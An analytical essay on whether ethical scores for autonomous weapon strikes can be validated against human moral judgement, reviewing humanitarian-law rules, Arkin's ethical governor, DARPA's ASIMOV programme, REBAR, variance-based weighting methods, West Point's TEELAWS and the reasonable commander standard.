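# Can the Ethical Permissibility of Autonomous Weapon Actions Be Validated Against Human Moral Judgement?

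## What it means to validate an ethical score for a strike

An ethical score for an autonomous weapon is a number, grade or yes/no output that indicates how ethically acceptable a strike would be, or how acceptable the weapon's conduct is in general. Several research programmes compute such scores. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can check them against human moral judgement, and about whose judgement would count.

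Suppose an armed drone patrolling a road behind enemy lines finds six enemy trucks parked about eighty metres from a working hospital. No operator is choosing its targets, and its software must return either "permitted" or "not permitted" before it fires. Validating that software means finding out whether people should trust its answer.

### The weapon and the rules

The drone is an autonomous weapon, meaning that once activated it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This definition closely follows the wording of *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the US Department of Defense directive (3000.09) that sets American policy on such weapons. People still set the patrol area, the kinds of target the drone should look for and the level of confidence required for a match. *Rolling Text* (2025), a working draft by the United Nations' expert group on these weapons (GGE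 on LAWS), states explicitly that a weapon remains autonomous even if an operator has set the parameters of its targets. If an operator had to choose each target, the Pentagon would class the drone as semi-autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that this category roughly matches what academics call "human in the loop".

Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the "standard view" and build their own base definition on it, though they find it too broad for most purposes because it includes landmines and anti-radiation missiles that armies have used for decades. Governments have moved toward a similar definition. In September 2026, the UN expert group adopted by consensus a report that characterises lethal autonomous weapons, its chair told delegates during preparations for the United Nations'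 *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The agreed wording largely follows the American one and adds that the weapon can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the November conference left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

So for now, the rules for the drone are largely the general rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. According to the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the rules on fighting are mainly in a treaty, the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), and in parallel customary law. Three of these rules are relevant to the trucks.

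Distinction is the rule that attacks may be directed only at combatants and military objectives. The trucks are lawful targets under this rule, but the hospital is not. Applying the rule is largely a matter of recognizing particular objects. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the law professor Aurel Sari observes that a general finding that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets does not help an attacker determine whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van. Sari gives the example of the Harpy, a fielded Israeli munition that circles over an area, compares radar emissions with a stored library of hostile signatures and dives on a match. Its designers and operators decided in advance that active enemy radars are lawful targets, but the weapon selects which emitter to hit.

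Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium*, a post on a 2018 Chatham House report, explains which harms count. Deaths among patients count, and so do foreseeable knock-on harms, however many causal steps separate them from the attack. For example, the count includes patients on ventilators who die that night because the blast cut the hospital's power. If the enemy executes prisoners in revenge, those deaths do not count, because the physical effects of the attack did not cause them. The post gives no threshold for "excessive". Neither the 1977 treaty nor military manuals explain how to interpret the word, and the ICRC's commentary leaves attackers "a fairly broad margin of judgment" provided they gather the information they should and weigh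 it reasonably and in good faith.

Harm is harder to weigh when it is uncertain. Suppose there is a 51 per cent chance that the nearest ward is empty and a 49 per cent chance that it holds forty patients, all of whom would die. A program that uses only the most likely outcome counts no deaths. A program that multiplies the deaths in each outcome by their probability counts 0.49 × 40, or about twenty. Both approaches had a defender in the exchange beneath the EJIL: Talk! post. Emanuela Gillard gave harm less weight the less likely it was. A commenter signing as JS replied that "expected" harm means harm the attacker strongly believes will happen, and that real targeting does not work by composite probabilities. Adil Haque objected that on JS's reading even a 49 per cent chance of grossly excessive harm would not rule out an attack, and also asked Gillard what legal basis there was for the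 discounting. Whoever writes the drone's software has to choose, knowingly or not, how to count uncertain harm.

Precautions in attack are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, even when the target is lawful. Queguiner, writing in the Red Cross's journal, draws them from Article 57 of the 1977 treaty. They include taking "constant care" to spare civilians, doing everything feasible to verify the target, and choosing weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians. When several targets offer a similar advantage, the attacker must pick the one that endangers civilians least. For the drone, this might mean using a smaller warhead or waiting twenty minutes until the trucks have driven on.

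### Lawful and permissible

An act is permissible if morality allows it, and a strike can satisfy all three rules without being permissible. Humanitarian law binds both sides alike, whichever of them started the war. Suppose the drone belongs to the aggressor, the trucks carry ammunition to troops defending their own capital, and the attacker expects the strike to kill two patients. The military advantage is real, and a commander acting in good faith could judge that the harm is not excessive. Some philosophers of war hold that soldiers who follow the rules do no wrong, whatever their cause. Others hold that killing defenders and patients to further an unjust invasion is wrong, however carefully the attacker acts. If the second group is right, this strike is lawful but morally impermissible.

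Military policy offers a less philosophical sign of the gap. According to the EJIL: Talk! post, belligerents often adopt limits stricter than the law's, which can rule out attacks whose civilian harm would not be legally excessive. This doesn't prove that those attacks would be immoral, since a military may hold back to keep allies or avoid bad publicity, but it does suggest that the people who order strikes treat lawfulness as a minimum.

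A strike can also be morally permissible but legally prohibited. If the trucks were carrying a militia on its way to massacre a village, destroying them would do little to win the war, so even modest harm to the hospital might be excessive on a narrow reading of "military advantage". Many people would still think the strike justified. A developer whose software returns "permitted" therefore has to say whether that means legally or morally permitted, because a legal adviser and a moral judge would count different outputs as errors.

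### What the score rates

The drone's output concerns a single strike. Other scores concern a weapon's general conduct. For example, a drone might score highly for holding fire in 97 of 100 simulated encounters near protected sites. A score can also rate a scenario's difficulty before anyone has acted. A convoy beside a hospital would be rated more difficult than one in empty desert.

A verdict on a strike, a grade for conduct and a difficulty rating each need different evidence. To check a verdict, testers need a judgement of that strike. To check a grade, they need a fair sample of encounters and a view on how many correct refusals offset one destroyed ward. A difficulty rating is unusual because it may need to predict disagreement among judges. Confusing the three leads to bad inferences, since a drone with an excellent grade can still be wrong about a particular hospital, and a scenario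 can be very difficult even if the strike in it is permissible.

Lawyers disagree about which of these objects the law requires someone to assess. As Sari describes it, the ICRC's position is that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins at activation, so whoever launches the drone must be satisfied at that moment that every strike it might make, across the whole area and period of its patrol, will be lawful. On this account, a rating should cover the drone's conduct over a mission. Sari answers that nobody can weigh harm to patients against the military advantage of hitting trucks before the drone has found any trucks. The longer working paper, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026), divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target in law and confirming that this particular object is the one characterised.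 The last step can only happen after launch, and proportionality can't be assessed until it is done.

That leaves three designs, according to Sari. The drone can return the decision to a human, which slows it down and defeats much of its purpose. It can break off whenever civilians or civilian objects are at risk, which is technically easiest but makes the weapon less useful. Or it can carry out the assessment itself, though Sari writes that assessing proportionality is widely agreed to be beyond current systems. Only this last design needs software that can classify a strike near a hospital as permitted, and validation matters most for this design.

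### Verification, validation and four meanings of "validated"

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether a system or measure captures what its makers want it to capture. Suppose the drone's specification requires it to return "not permitted" if expected civilian deaths exceed five. If engineers run ten thousand simulated cases and the software follows the rule every time, they have verified it. Whether five is the right limit, and whether any fixed number could be, are questions of validation that more of these simulations would not help answer.

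American policy calls for both. A letter from US Senator Gallego (2026) describes Directive 3000.09 as guiding procedures that ensure weapons "function as expected and intended". A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 had ordered an update of the directive, as part of what DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes as a push to speed up military adoption of AI. The senator wrote because a hasty revision might compress testing, verification and validation. Thorough testing of this kind would catch a drone that fires at the wrong truck, but not one that does exactly what its designers intended when they were mistaken about what is permissible.

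(Targeting staff use the same words differently. In NATO's targeting cycle, "validation" is the stage that determines whether a proposed target is a lawful military objective, and the duty to "verify" in Article 57 concerns targets too, so a "validated target" tells us nothing about a validated score.)

When developers call an ethical score "validated", they may have any of four things in mind.

The weakest form of validation is to show that the score is stable, meaning that it stays the same when the same case is scored again or when irrelevant details change, such as the color of the trucks or the order of the sensor reports. Psychologists call this reliability. It is worth having but easy to achieve, since even a program that answers "permitted" to every case is perfectly stable.

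Agreement with human judgement is a stronger claim. Testers collect human judgements to compare with the score, called reference judgements, often by asking people about short written cases called vignettes. Then they count how often the score and the judgements match. A poor score can still match often. If the judges reject 80 strikes out of 100, a program that always answers "not permitted" agrees with them 80 per cent of the time without using any information about the strikes.

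A score may also agree with the judges while measuring a stand-in for permissibility, such as the casualty count. A further claim is therefore that the score measures permissibility itself, which psychologists call construct validity. Stand-ins are hard to avoid in weapons. Sari notes that the SPICE-250, a guided munition with automatic target recognition, classifies objects by proxy features instead of the legally relevant ones. An ethical score can likewise use proxies for moral features, and the test set may not reveal this. If every objectionable strike in the set also kills many people, a score that counts expected deaths could match a panel of officers on every convoy in the set and still approve killing one patient to destroy a truckload of tents.

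The last claim is that the score holds up in new conditions. A program tested on desert roads in daylight may fail in a city at night, and the enemy has a strong incentive to change the conditions. Once enemy drivers learn that drones hold fire near hospitals, they will park there, and a vehicle's location will no longer be the evidence of innocence that it was throughout testing. The problem is worse for weapons that keep learning after deployment, because the program in use is no longer the one that passed. Lundgren and Wood think such systems almost certainly could not go through the testing required to field them lawfully.

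### No instrument for permissibility

Engineers validate a laser range-finder by pointing it at a target whose distance they have already measured another way. If the tape measure shows 400 metres and the range-finder shows 412, the error is 12 metres, and anyone who doubts it can measure again. Parts of the drone's task can be checked the same way. Someone can inspect the trucks to see whether they are military, and investigators can count the dead and compare the total with the forecast. Permissibility cannot be measured like this, because it depends on whether the strike was acceptable given what the attacker could have known beforehand, and two people with all the facts may disagree about that.

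Testers therefore need another standard to compare the score against, and the main positions in the debate differ over what it should be. One is that trained commanders should be the standard, because they make these decisions professionally and the law already appeals to what a "reasonable commander" would have done. Another is that the public should be the standard, because armed forces kill in its name and its members may be among the dead. A third is that the score should be checked against law and stated norms, which are written down in advance and do not vary with who is on the panel. Sceptics argue that no such validation is possible, because agreement with people or texts shows only that the score matches them, and they may be wrong about the hospital too.

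## How existing ethical scores are computed

Published ethical scores rate different things. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, the oldest, classifies a single strike as permissible or not. Projects funded by the Pentagon's research agency grade a weapon over many simulated missions, and a training program at West Point scores the plans of people who would use such a weapon. In each case, people supply the moral content beforehand as rules, cut-offs, tables or starting probabilities, and the software combines these inputs.

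### The ethical governor

In 2007 Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, set out a design for a robot that could use lethal force within the laws of war. By 2009 he and two colleagues had a prototype of one part of it running in simulation, with funding from the US Army. They named this part a governor, after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. If the proposed action is lethal, the governor either allows it or blocks it and reports the reason.

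Its rules are constraints. Each constraint is either a prohibition or an obligation, and includes its source, a description for human readers and a logical condition that the program can evaluate. For example, one prohibition protects cultural property, and its condition is that the weapon has identified a target near a cultural landmark. Constraints from the law of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them requires two-key permission. Rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may fire during a particular mission, go into short-term memory.

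A proposed strike has to pass several checks in sequence. The governor first compares the certainty of the sensor data about the target with a threshold for that mission. It then checks the prohibitions and blocks the strike if any of them applies. If none does, it checks for an obligation that applies, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged". If there is no such obligation, the weapon does not fire, even though no rule forbids the strike.

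The governor checks proportionality last. It starts with the most effective weapon on board and considers each position from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards positions that would break a prohibition, estimates the casualties and the damage to buildings for the rest, and keeps the least harmful. It then uses a table to determine whether that much harm is acceptable given the target's military necessity, rated from 1 to 5. If the harm is too great, the governor tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon passes, the shot stays blocked.

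| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage the governor accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

Arkin's team described these values as purely hypothetical, and a real table would need a lot of moral argument. Row 5 permits every level of harm, so a target of the highest importance always passes this check. Rows 3 and 4 are identical, so raising a target's importance from 3 to 4 changes nothing.

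The six trucks are parked eighty metres (about 260 feet) from the hospital. In the prototype's sample figures, a 500-pound bomb has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy. It can damage buildings up to 500 feet from the point of impact, harm combatants up to 1,000 feet away and harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A bomb aimed straight at the trucks would damage the hospital, which is prohibited, so the governor would search for an impact point on the far side of the trucks. It could find one that still destroyed them, but the patients would remain within 2,000 feet and count towards the casualty estimate. The verdict would then depend on how many patients someone has decided can die before "low" collateral damage becomes "medium".

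The team described two demonstrations. In the first, the governor blocked an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In the second, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found an impact point that spared both buildings and approved a 500-pound bomb, although the blast could kill anyone in the taxi.

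In the second case, the governor could select the bomb without comparing it with the drone's Hellfire missiles, because it starts with the most effective weapon and stops as soon as the harm is tolerable. In the sample figures, a Hellfire endangers civilians only within 20 feet. It had just a 20 per cent chance of destroying the convoy, so the bomb may have been the better choice, but an officer judging the case might still want to consider the missile first.

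Human input to the governor consists of writing the constraints, setting the certainty thresholds and rating each target's necessity. The design assumes that sensors will eventually distinguish combatants from civilians accurately enough. The demonstrations ran in the Georgia Tech laboratory's own simulator and included no comparison with the judgements of officers or lawyers. The conclusion of Arkin's 2007 report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008), calls these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision". Arkin later told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand such a project to the Defense Department and "get little or no feedback".

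### ASIMOV

The governor can block a strike, but it doesn't measure how ethically a weapon behaves overall. In January 2024 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, invited proposals for such a measure. Its solicitation, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), asked for benchmarks to quantify the ethical difficulty of a mission and a weapon's readiness to carry it out ethically. That December, DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organizations: Lockheed Martin, RTX, Saab, CoVar, Kitware, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales. The teams were to build the measuring tools, not the weapons or their algorithms.

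DARPA wanted a measure like the technology readiness levels that engineers have used since the 1970s to describe how mature a technology is. It started from the Pentagon's five principles for AI, under which a system should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Each team had to break these principles down into behaviours, and the behaviours into observables, which a tester can record, such as whether the target was on a no-strike list. The measure also had to reflect "military operational values", and DARPA singled out adherence to the commander's intent, so a weapon could score points for obedience as well as for restraint.

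Under the solicitation, DARPA would also grade the benchmarks themselves on coverage and repeatability. Coverage is the share of cases that a benchmark can measure, so one that handles 800 out of 1,000 has 80 per cent coverage. Repeatability is the share of only slightly different cases that get the same score, so if 30 out of 50 do, repeatability is 60 per cent. The targets were 80 per cent coverage and 68 per cent repeatability in the first phase, and 95 per cent for both in the second.

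DARPA includes returning the "correct level" in its definition of repeatability, but its worked example measures only whether scores match. This tests stability, and a benchmark can pass while being consistently wrong about which strikes are acceptable.

Two groups in the plan might notice such an error. A government team would run its own tests of the benchmarks, and a separate group on ethical, legal and societal implications would assess the simulated scenes and review the weapons' performance "from a human vantage point". The second group is the closest thing in the plan to a panel of human judges, but the solicitation set no target for how often the scores should agree with its judgements.

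When DARPA announced the contracts, the programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible," and called the work "wildly aspirational". Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at the agency, told The New Republic that it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics, which implies that a clear failure would also be worth funding.

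In the same article, a philosopher from a rejected team compared the award to Raytheon, now part of RTX, to a satirical headline, because the company would also make the weapons. The philosopher Peter Asaro, who campaigns for robot arms control, replied that contractors set the ethical terms for their own weapons anyway. His deeper objection was that people develop moral character by making mistakes and learning from them over a lifetime, not by repetition, as a machine might practise chess billions of times. This counts against training a machine to be ethical, but less against ASIMOV, which only tries to grade machines, because an examiner can grade conduct without knowing how it was acquired.

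ASIMOV had two twelve-month phases, the second optional. In January 2026 the programme page, DARPA's *ASIMOV*, still described aims and gave no results. The teams have released all the public material that has appeared since the awards. Saab, for instance, describes a method called "incremental stressing", which resembles adaptive testing, where the difficulty of the next question depends on the answers so far. Other teams have published designs, and one has published scores for a simulated drone.

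### Readiness levels from a tree of claims

Arkin returned to the problem with DARPA funding, together with Alan Wagner of Penn State and two colleagues at Lockheed Martin. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, they reuse the convoy, hospital and taxi from the governor's demonstration but grade the weapon instead of the strike.

Arkin and colleagues start with the claim that the weapon acts ethically. Nobody can prove this directly, so they replace it with five smaller claims, one for each of the Pentagon's principles. They keep dividing these until they reach claims that a tester can support with observations from a simulation. For the drone, the claim that it takes due care might eventually rest on a log entry showing that it detected the hospital before it selected the trucks. They call the resulting tree an Ethics Knowledge Graph. Safety engineers use similar trees,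 called assurance cases, to argue that a system is safe.

The result for each principle is an integer, sometimes with letters after it. The integer describes compliance with humanitarian law. Zero means that the proposed use is illegal, and 1 is the minimum for legality as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers stand for percentage improvements over that minimum. The letters record ethical abilities beyond what the law requires:

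- A is for double intention, which means actively trying to reduce civilian deaths and accepting some cost to do so, instead of merely not intending them.
- B is for honour, for example breaking off a lawful attack that would be dishonourable.
- C is for assurance about whether the war itself is just.
- D is for help with hard choices, such as how to respond to an armed child.

Keeping the letters separate from the integer lets a user see whether a rating concerns law or ethics. The letters aren't school grades, and a weapon could have several of them. The integer is harder to interpret. A strike near a hospital is either lawful or unlawful, so it isn't obvious what it would mean for a weapon to be 20 per cent more lawful than the minimum. It might mean that the weapon breaks the law less often, or that it leaves a wider margin before harm becomes excessive, and these would need different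 measurements.

The final level depends on ethical difficulty, ethical capability and ethical activity. Ethical difficulty describes the mission. Ethical capability describes the weapon, and assessors work it out from the weapon's design, specifications and test records. Both values are set before any simulation starts. Ethical activity is how the weapon behaves in the simulation, and it can vary from run to run. Arkin and colleagues don't give a formula for combining the three, though the choice of formula can greatly affect the final level. Suppose a drone has an excellent design and thorough test records, but hits the hospital in one run out of a hundred. A formula that averages the inputs might still give it a high level, while one that takes the worst input would not.

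The human input is the lawyer's baseline and the designers' choice of claims and evidence. Arkin and colleagues describe the graph as still under development and report no scores, so outsiders cannot yet compare its scores with anyone's judgement.

### A readiness score with results

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method and has produced numerical results. The benchmark comes from a group that includes Kitware and the simulation company Duality, which had announced that it was working with both Kitware and CoVar on ASIMOV (Duality AI, 2025). Like Arkin's graph, the REBAR tree starts from the five principles. Its test version divides them into 43 attributes, then 121 behaviours, and finally 135 observables.

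Every observable has a difficulty from 0 to 100, which people set by filling in a table. The published example, for detecting vehicles from the air, lists four factors: hours from solar noon, rain, fog and altitude. The software looks up each factor's rating and takes the lowest. A flight at 3,000 metres, five hours from noon, with fog at level 2 and rain at level 1, gets a difficulty of 20 because light rain has the lowest rating of the four.

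Diller and colleagues use the lowest rating so that a success never certifies a weapon for more than it has shown. This is cautious but has odd effects. In the example table, a flight in the thickest fog at the highest altitude would rate only 10 if it wasn't raining. The table also rates how hard it is to see. Misidentifying a vehicle can have terrible moral consequences, but a commander might struggle to decide what to do about trucks beside a hospital even when all four factors are at their easiest, with the drone flying low at noon in clear, dry weather. Users can change the tables, and the team's own experiments varied the density and proximity of civilians as well as concealment and the direction of approach.

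If the weapon passes an observable, it receives a score equal to that observable's difficulty, adjusted slightly for doing better or worse than the threshold. If it fails, the observable does not count toward the score but lowers a separate "confidence" figure. The score at each higher level of the tree is the lowest successful score below it.

In the paper's example, a weapon faces three observables with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50. In the first run it passes all three, so its score is 30 with 100 per cent confidence. In the second it fails the easiest one, so its score rises to 50, the lowest difficulty it passed, while its confidence falls to about 67 per cent. Averaged over both runs, its score is 40 with 83 per cent confidence. Had it passed everything twice, it would have scored 30 with 100 per cent confidence, so a procurement officer who compared only the scores would prefer the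 weapon that failed. The confidence figure does record the failure, and Diller and colleagues chose this approach to track successes and failures independently.

The team then tested a simulated quadcopter that had to find and report targets such as a mobile radar. They ran it in 215 configurations, which produced twelve levels of difficulty. The drone classified objects well and usually completed its mission, but its confidence figures for not marking targets near civilian bystanders were low, even in the easy configurations. Diller and colleagues conclude that it should not be deployed where bystanders are likely.

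Few people would dispute that conclusion, which shows that the benchmark can detect a dangerous weakness in a drone that otherwise performs well. This is verification, though, because the test relies on a preset rule for how close to a bystander is too close for a given target.

Specialists in both robotics and the military domain have to build the tree, a task the team calls highly labour-intensive. A user describes the scenario in ordinary language, and a language model converts the description into simulation settings. The team ran its own benchmark on its own drone, and it reports no test by outsiders and no comparison of its scores with human judgements.

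### Weighting force protection against proportionality

REBAR avoids trading one value off against another by taking the minimum. A score that adds values together needs weights, and someone has to choose them. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, try to derive the weights from the simulation itself. Because a simulator can generate far more choices than a commander could judge, they have people design the ethical measures beforehand and pick from a few options at the end, while the software sets the weights in between.

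All three work at the University of New South Wales, which has one of the ASIMOV contracts. According to the ASU News article *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*, Deane-Peter Baker leads that project. Akay and colleagues acknowledge a Pentagon subcontract but do not name the programme.

In one example, an autonomous weapon faces a light armoured formation approaching a friendly patrol, and its sensors detect no civilians. The task is to rank two scenarios in which the weapon might operate, using two attributes, force protection (which stands in for military advantage) and proportionality. Scenario 1 has an average utility of 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, while scenario 2 has 8 and 10. The ranking therefore depends on how the attributes are weighted. Scenario 1 ranks higher whenever force protection gets more than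 6/13 of the weight, or about 0.46.

These methods derive the weights from each attribute's variance, which is how much its utility varies between simulated situations. For force protection, the variance is 7.0 in scenario 1 and 2.5 in scenario 2, so scenario 1 accounts for 74 per cent of the total and scenario 2 for 26 per cent. For proportionality, the variance is 1.0 in scenario 1 and 4.0 in scenario 2, so the shares are 20 and 80 per cent.

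The first method calculates the entropy of each pair of shares, −Σ p ln p, which measures how evenly they are spread. Force protection has an entropy of 0.576 and proportionality 0.500. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.54 and 0.46. Scenario 1 then scores 0.54 × 15 + 0.46 × 4 = 9.94, and scenario 2 scores 8.92.

The second method adds the judgement of one subject-matter expert, who independently estimates the shares at 70 and 30 per cent for force protection and 10 and 90 per cent for proportionality. The software then measures how far the simulated shares p depart from the expert's shares q, using the formula Σ p log(p/q). In base-10 logarithms, this comes to 0.0014 for force protection and 0.0193 for proportionality. Scaled to sum to 1, these values give weights of 0.07 and 0.93, which reverse the ranking.

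| Method | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the simulated shares | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Departure from the expert's shares | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Difference in entropy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 |

Akay and colleagues take the reversal as evidence that human judgement should be part of the process. But the weight of 0.93 reflects that the expert's estimate for proportionality was further from the simulation, not that the expert considers proportionality thirteen times as important as force protection. If the expert had estimated 20 and 80 per cent, matching the simulated shares, the departure would have been zero. Proportionality would then have had no weight, and scenario 1 would have won by 15 to 8, even if the expert cared about proportionality just as much.

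The other two methods also have problems. Akay and colleagues say that an attribute should not get a high weight if its variance is similar in every scenario. Entropy is highest in that situation, so the first method gives a higher weight to the attributes they meant to penalise. The third method takes each attribute's entropy and subtracts one minus the other attribute's entropy. With only two attributes, both results equal the sum of the two entropies minus one, so the weights are always 0.50 each, regardless of the simulation results.

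Taking weights from variance also has a more general problem. Akay and colleagues write that if casualties remain high across all scenarios, casualties should count for less, because they do little to distinguish the options. This makes sense for ranking, since forty patients dying under every option doesn't help anyone choose between them. But those deaths may be the best reason to reject every option, and a ranking always puts one first. This matters because Akay and colleagues suggest that an autonomous weapon could use the same approach to decide whether to fire.

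The numbers are illustrative. Akay and colleagues drew 1,200 values from a distribution to approximate a simulator, 300 for each combination of scenario and attribute. The averages of 15, 8 and 10 don't fit the scale from 0 to 1 that the paper defines for utilities. More importantly, Akay and colleagues assume that the problem of measuring the ethical attributes is already solved, and they leave indicators for proportionality to future work. The only human input in the example is one expert's four percentages. Nobody compared the rankings with what commanders would choose, and the paper reports no outside test.

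### TEELAWS

*Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bartelt, 2026) describes Training Ethical Employment of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (TEELAWS), a program that includes an ethical score. The company Perceptronics Solutions developed it with the US Military Academy at West Point, and three cadets worked on it as their final-year project. Students in PY201, an introductory ethics course at the academy, were trying it out in April 2026.

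TEELAWS rates the person in command. A cadet plays a tactical decision game that describes the terrain, the enemy, the human teams and the capabilities of an autonomous weapon, and then chooses a course of action. An action such as an ambush consists of many smaller tasks, and the cadet assigns each one to the weapon, a human team or the commander.

The software analyses each course of action with a Bayesian model, which starts with a probability and revises it in light of evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model starts with an 80 per cent probability that a call for fire is lawful. A report then arrives that civilian cars are nearby. If such reports accompany 15 per cent of lawful calls and 60 per cent of unlawful ones, the revised probability is (0.8 × 0.15) / (0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.6), or 50 per cent. Whoever builds such a model has to supply the starting probability and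 the two rates, and much of the judgement lies in choosing these numbers.

Bartelt explains the output, called an ethical score, as the model's confidence that an action complies with the law of armed conflict. A high score therefore doesn't show that the action is morally permissible. It also doesn't measure how good the action is. A plan that barely complies, but with 95 per cent confidence, would score higher than a far more humane plan about which the model has less information.

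The program also identifies which features of the situation most influenced the score, and uses them to coach the cadet. This may well be its most useful function. Major Grace Ryan, who advised the project, says the coaching helped classes discuss how legal and ethical considerations fitted with the mission and their tolerance for risk. These discussions can be valuable even if the score is somewhat inaccurate, because an instructor is there to question it.

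The academy's account does not mention any comparison between the scores and the judgements of experienced commanders, military lawyers or ethicists. The people who used the software in the PY201 trial had not built it, but they were students it was coaching. Boston Graf, the cadet who led the project, hopes every Basic Officer Leadership Course will eventually use it, but officers who had trained with the score would be less independent judges of it.

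## The view that trained commanders are the right standard

If testers did compare these scores with human judgements, experienced commanders would be an obvious choice of judge. The value of destroying six trucks depends on facts that most people wouldn't think to ask about. Trucks carrying fuel to a stalled armoured column may decide tomorrow's battle, while the same trucks returning empty are worth little. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* summarises a 2016 meeting of about twenty experts from sixteen countries, one of whom said that the advantage of killing an enemy leader similarly depends on how easily the enemy could find a replacement and whether the attacker could exploit the confusion. Commanders make such estimates as part of their job. A civilian ethicist could weigh the deaths in the hospital as well as any officer, but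 would have to rely on someone else's estimate of the military advantage.

Commanders are also accountable for their decisions. The 1977 treaty makes them responsible for their troops' compliance, and an officer who orders an excessive attack can go to prison. This gives commanders a reason for careful judgement that survey respondents lack. But it supports trusting commanders in the field more than trusting a panel of them, because an officer who judges a vignette isn't accountable for the outcome either.

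The third argument is that the law already uses commanders as the standard, since lawyers commonly test proportionality by asking what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available.

### Whose view the law takes

The treaty prohibits "excessive" harm and doesn't mention a reasonable commander. The best-known statement of the standard is in a 2000 report to the prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A committee was advising the prosecutor on whether to investigate NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, which killed about 500 civilians. It recommended against an investigation, but it had to explain how to tell whether an attack was disproportionate.

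The committee found extreme cases easy to judge. An air force may not bomb a refugee camp just because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, but it may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing nearby. For the cases in between, it listed four unresolved questions: how to weigh military advantage against civilian harm, what to count as either, over what time and area to count it, and how much danger commanders must accept for their own troops to spare civilians. It thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh advantage and harm differently, and it suggested using the values of the "reasonable military commander". It gave no argument for preferring the commander to the lawyer. It also expected commanders with different training, combat experience and national histories to disagree about close cases, although many would agree about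 clear ones.

Three years later, judges at the same tribunal, the ICTY, worded the standard differently in *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003). They asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected excessive civilian casualties. This person has the commander's information and faces the commander's situation, but doesn't have to be a soldier or share a soldier's sense of how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify. A panel of well-briefed civilians might qualify. Galić was himself a trained and experienced commander. He led the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo for almost two years, and the judges convicted him of crimes against the city's civilians. Under a "reasonable commander" standard, being reasonable therefore matters at least as much as being a commander.

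Both versions rule out hindsight. If the drone's sensors suggested that the ward was empty, testers must show the judges the same sensor data and must not tell them that forty patients died.

Lawyers still disagree about whether the standard should refer to a commander. Some experts at the 2016 meeting traced the phrase to international criminal law, which deals with individual guilt, and one wanted to drop "military commander" when discussing the rules that bind states. Several others wanted to keep it because the person making the decision has military training and experience. The jurist Michael Bothe, whom Gisel quotes, found the standard unsatisfactory unless lawyers define the commander "in more civilian terms".

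They also disagree about whether the test is subjective or objective. In *‘Excessive’ ambiguity*, Wright (2012) describes asking a panel at a US Army course whether there was any consensus on the meaning of "excessive". An Israeli military legal planner, a Red Cross legal adviser and an American commentator gave answers ranging from damage that would "shock the conscience" to damage that was "unreasonable", a much lower threshold. Wright, who went on to advise a division headquarters in Iraq, concluded that nobody can define the word and proposed a test that combines subjective and objective elements.

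The choice of test determines the reference judgement for validation. If the test is purely subjective, the reference is the honest opinion of the officer who ordered the strike, and no panel can contradict it. An autonomous weapon has no such officer at the moment it selects a target. If the test is objective, the reference is what a hypothetical reasonable person would decide. A panel of real officers provides only evidence of that decision, because seven out of ten might approve a strike that a reasonable commander would refuse.

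The reasonable commander standard may also not give a single answer. One expert at the 2016 meeting described an attack expected to kill the leader of the Islamic State group, two junior commanders and about fifteen civilians, and to damage a nearby school. The expert thought there was no straight answer about whether the attack would be proportionate. Most of the others felt that the law could still work if it left commanders some latitude. A court can accept either decision as reasonable, but software that returns "permitted" or "not permitted" has to choose one. A test based on this standard would have to accept both outputs in such cases, so it could show that a score is within the range of reasonable opinion but not that it is correct.

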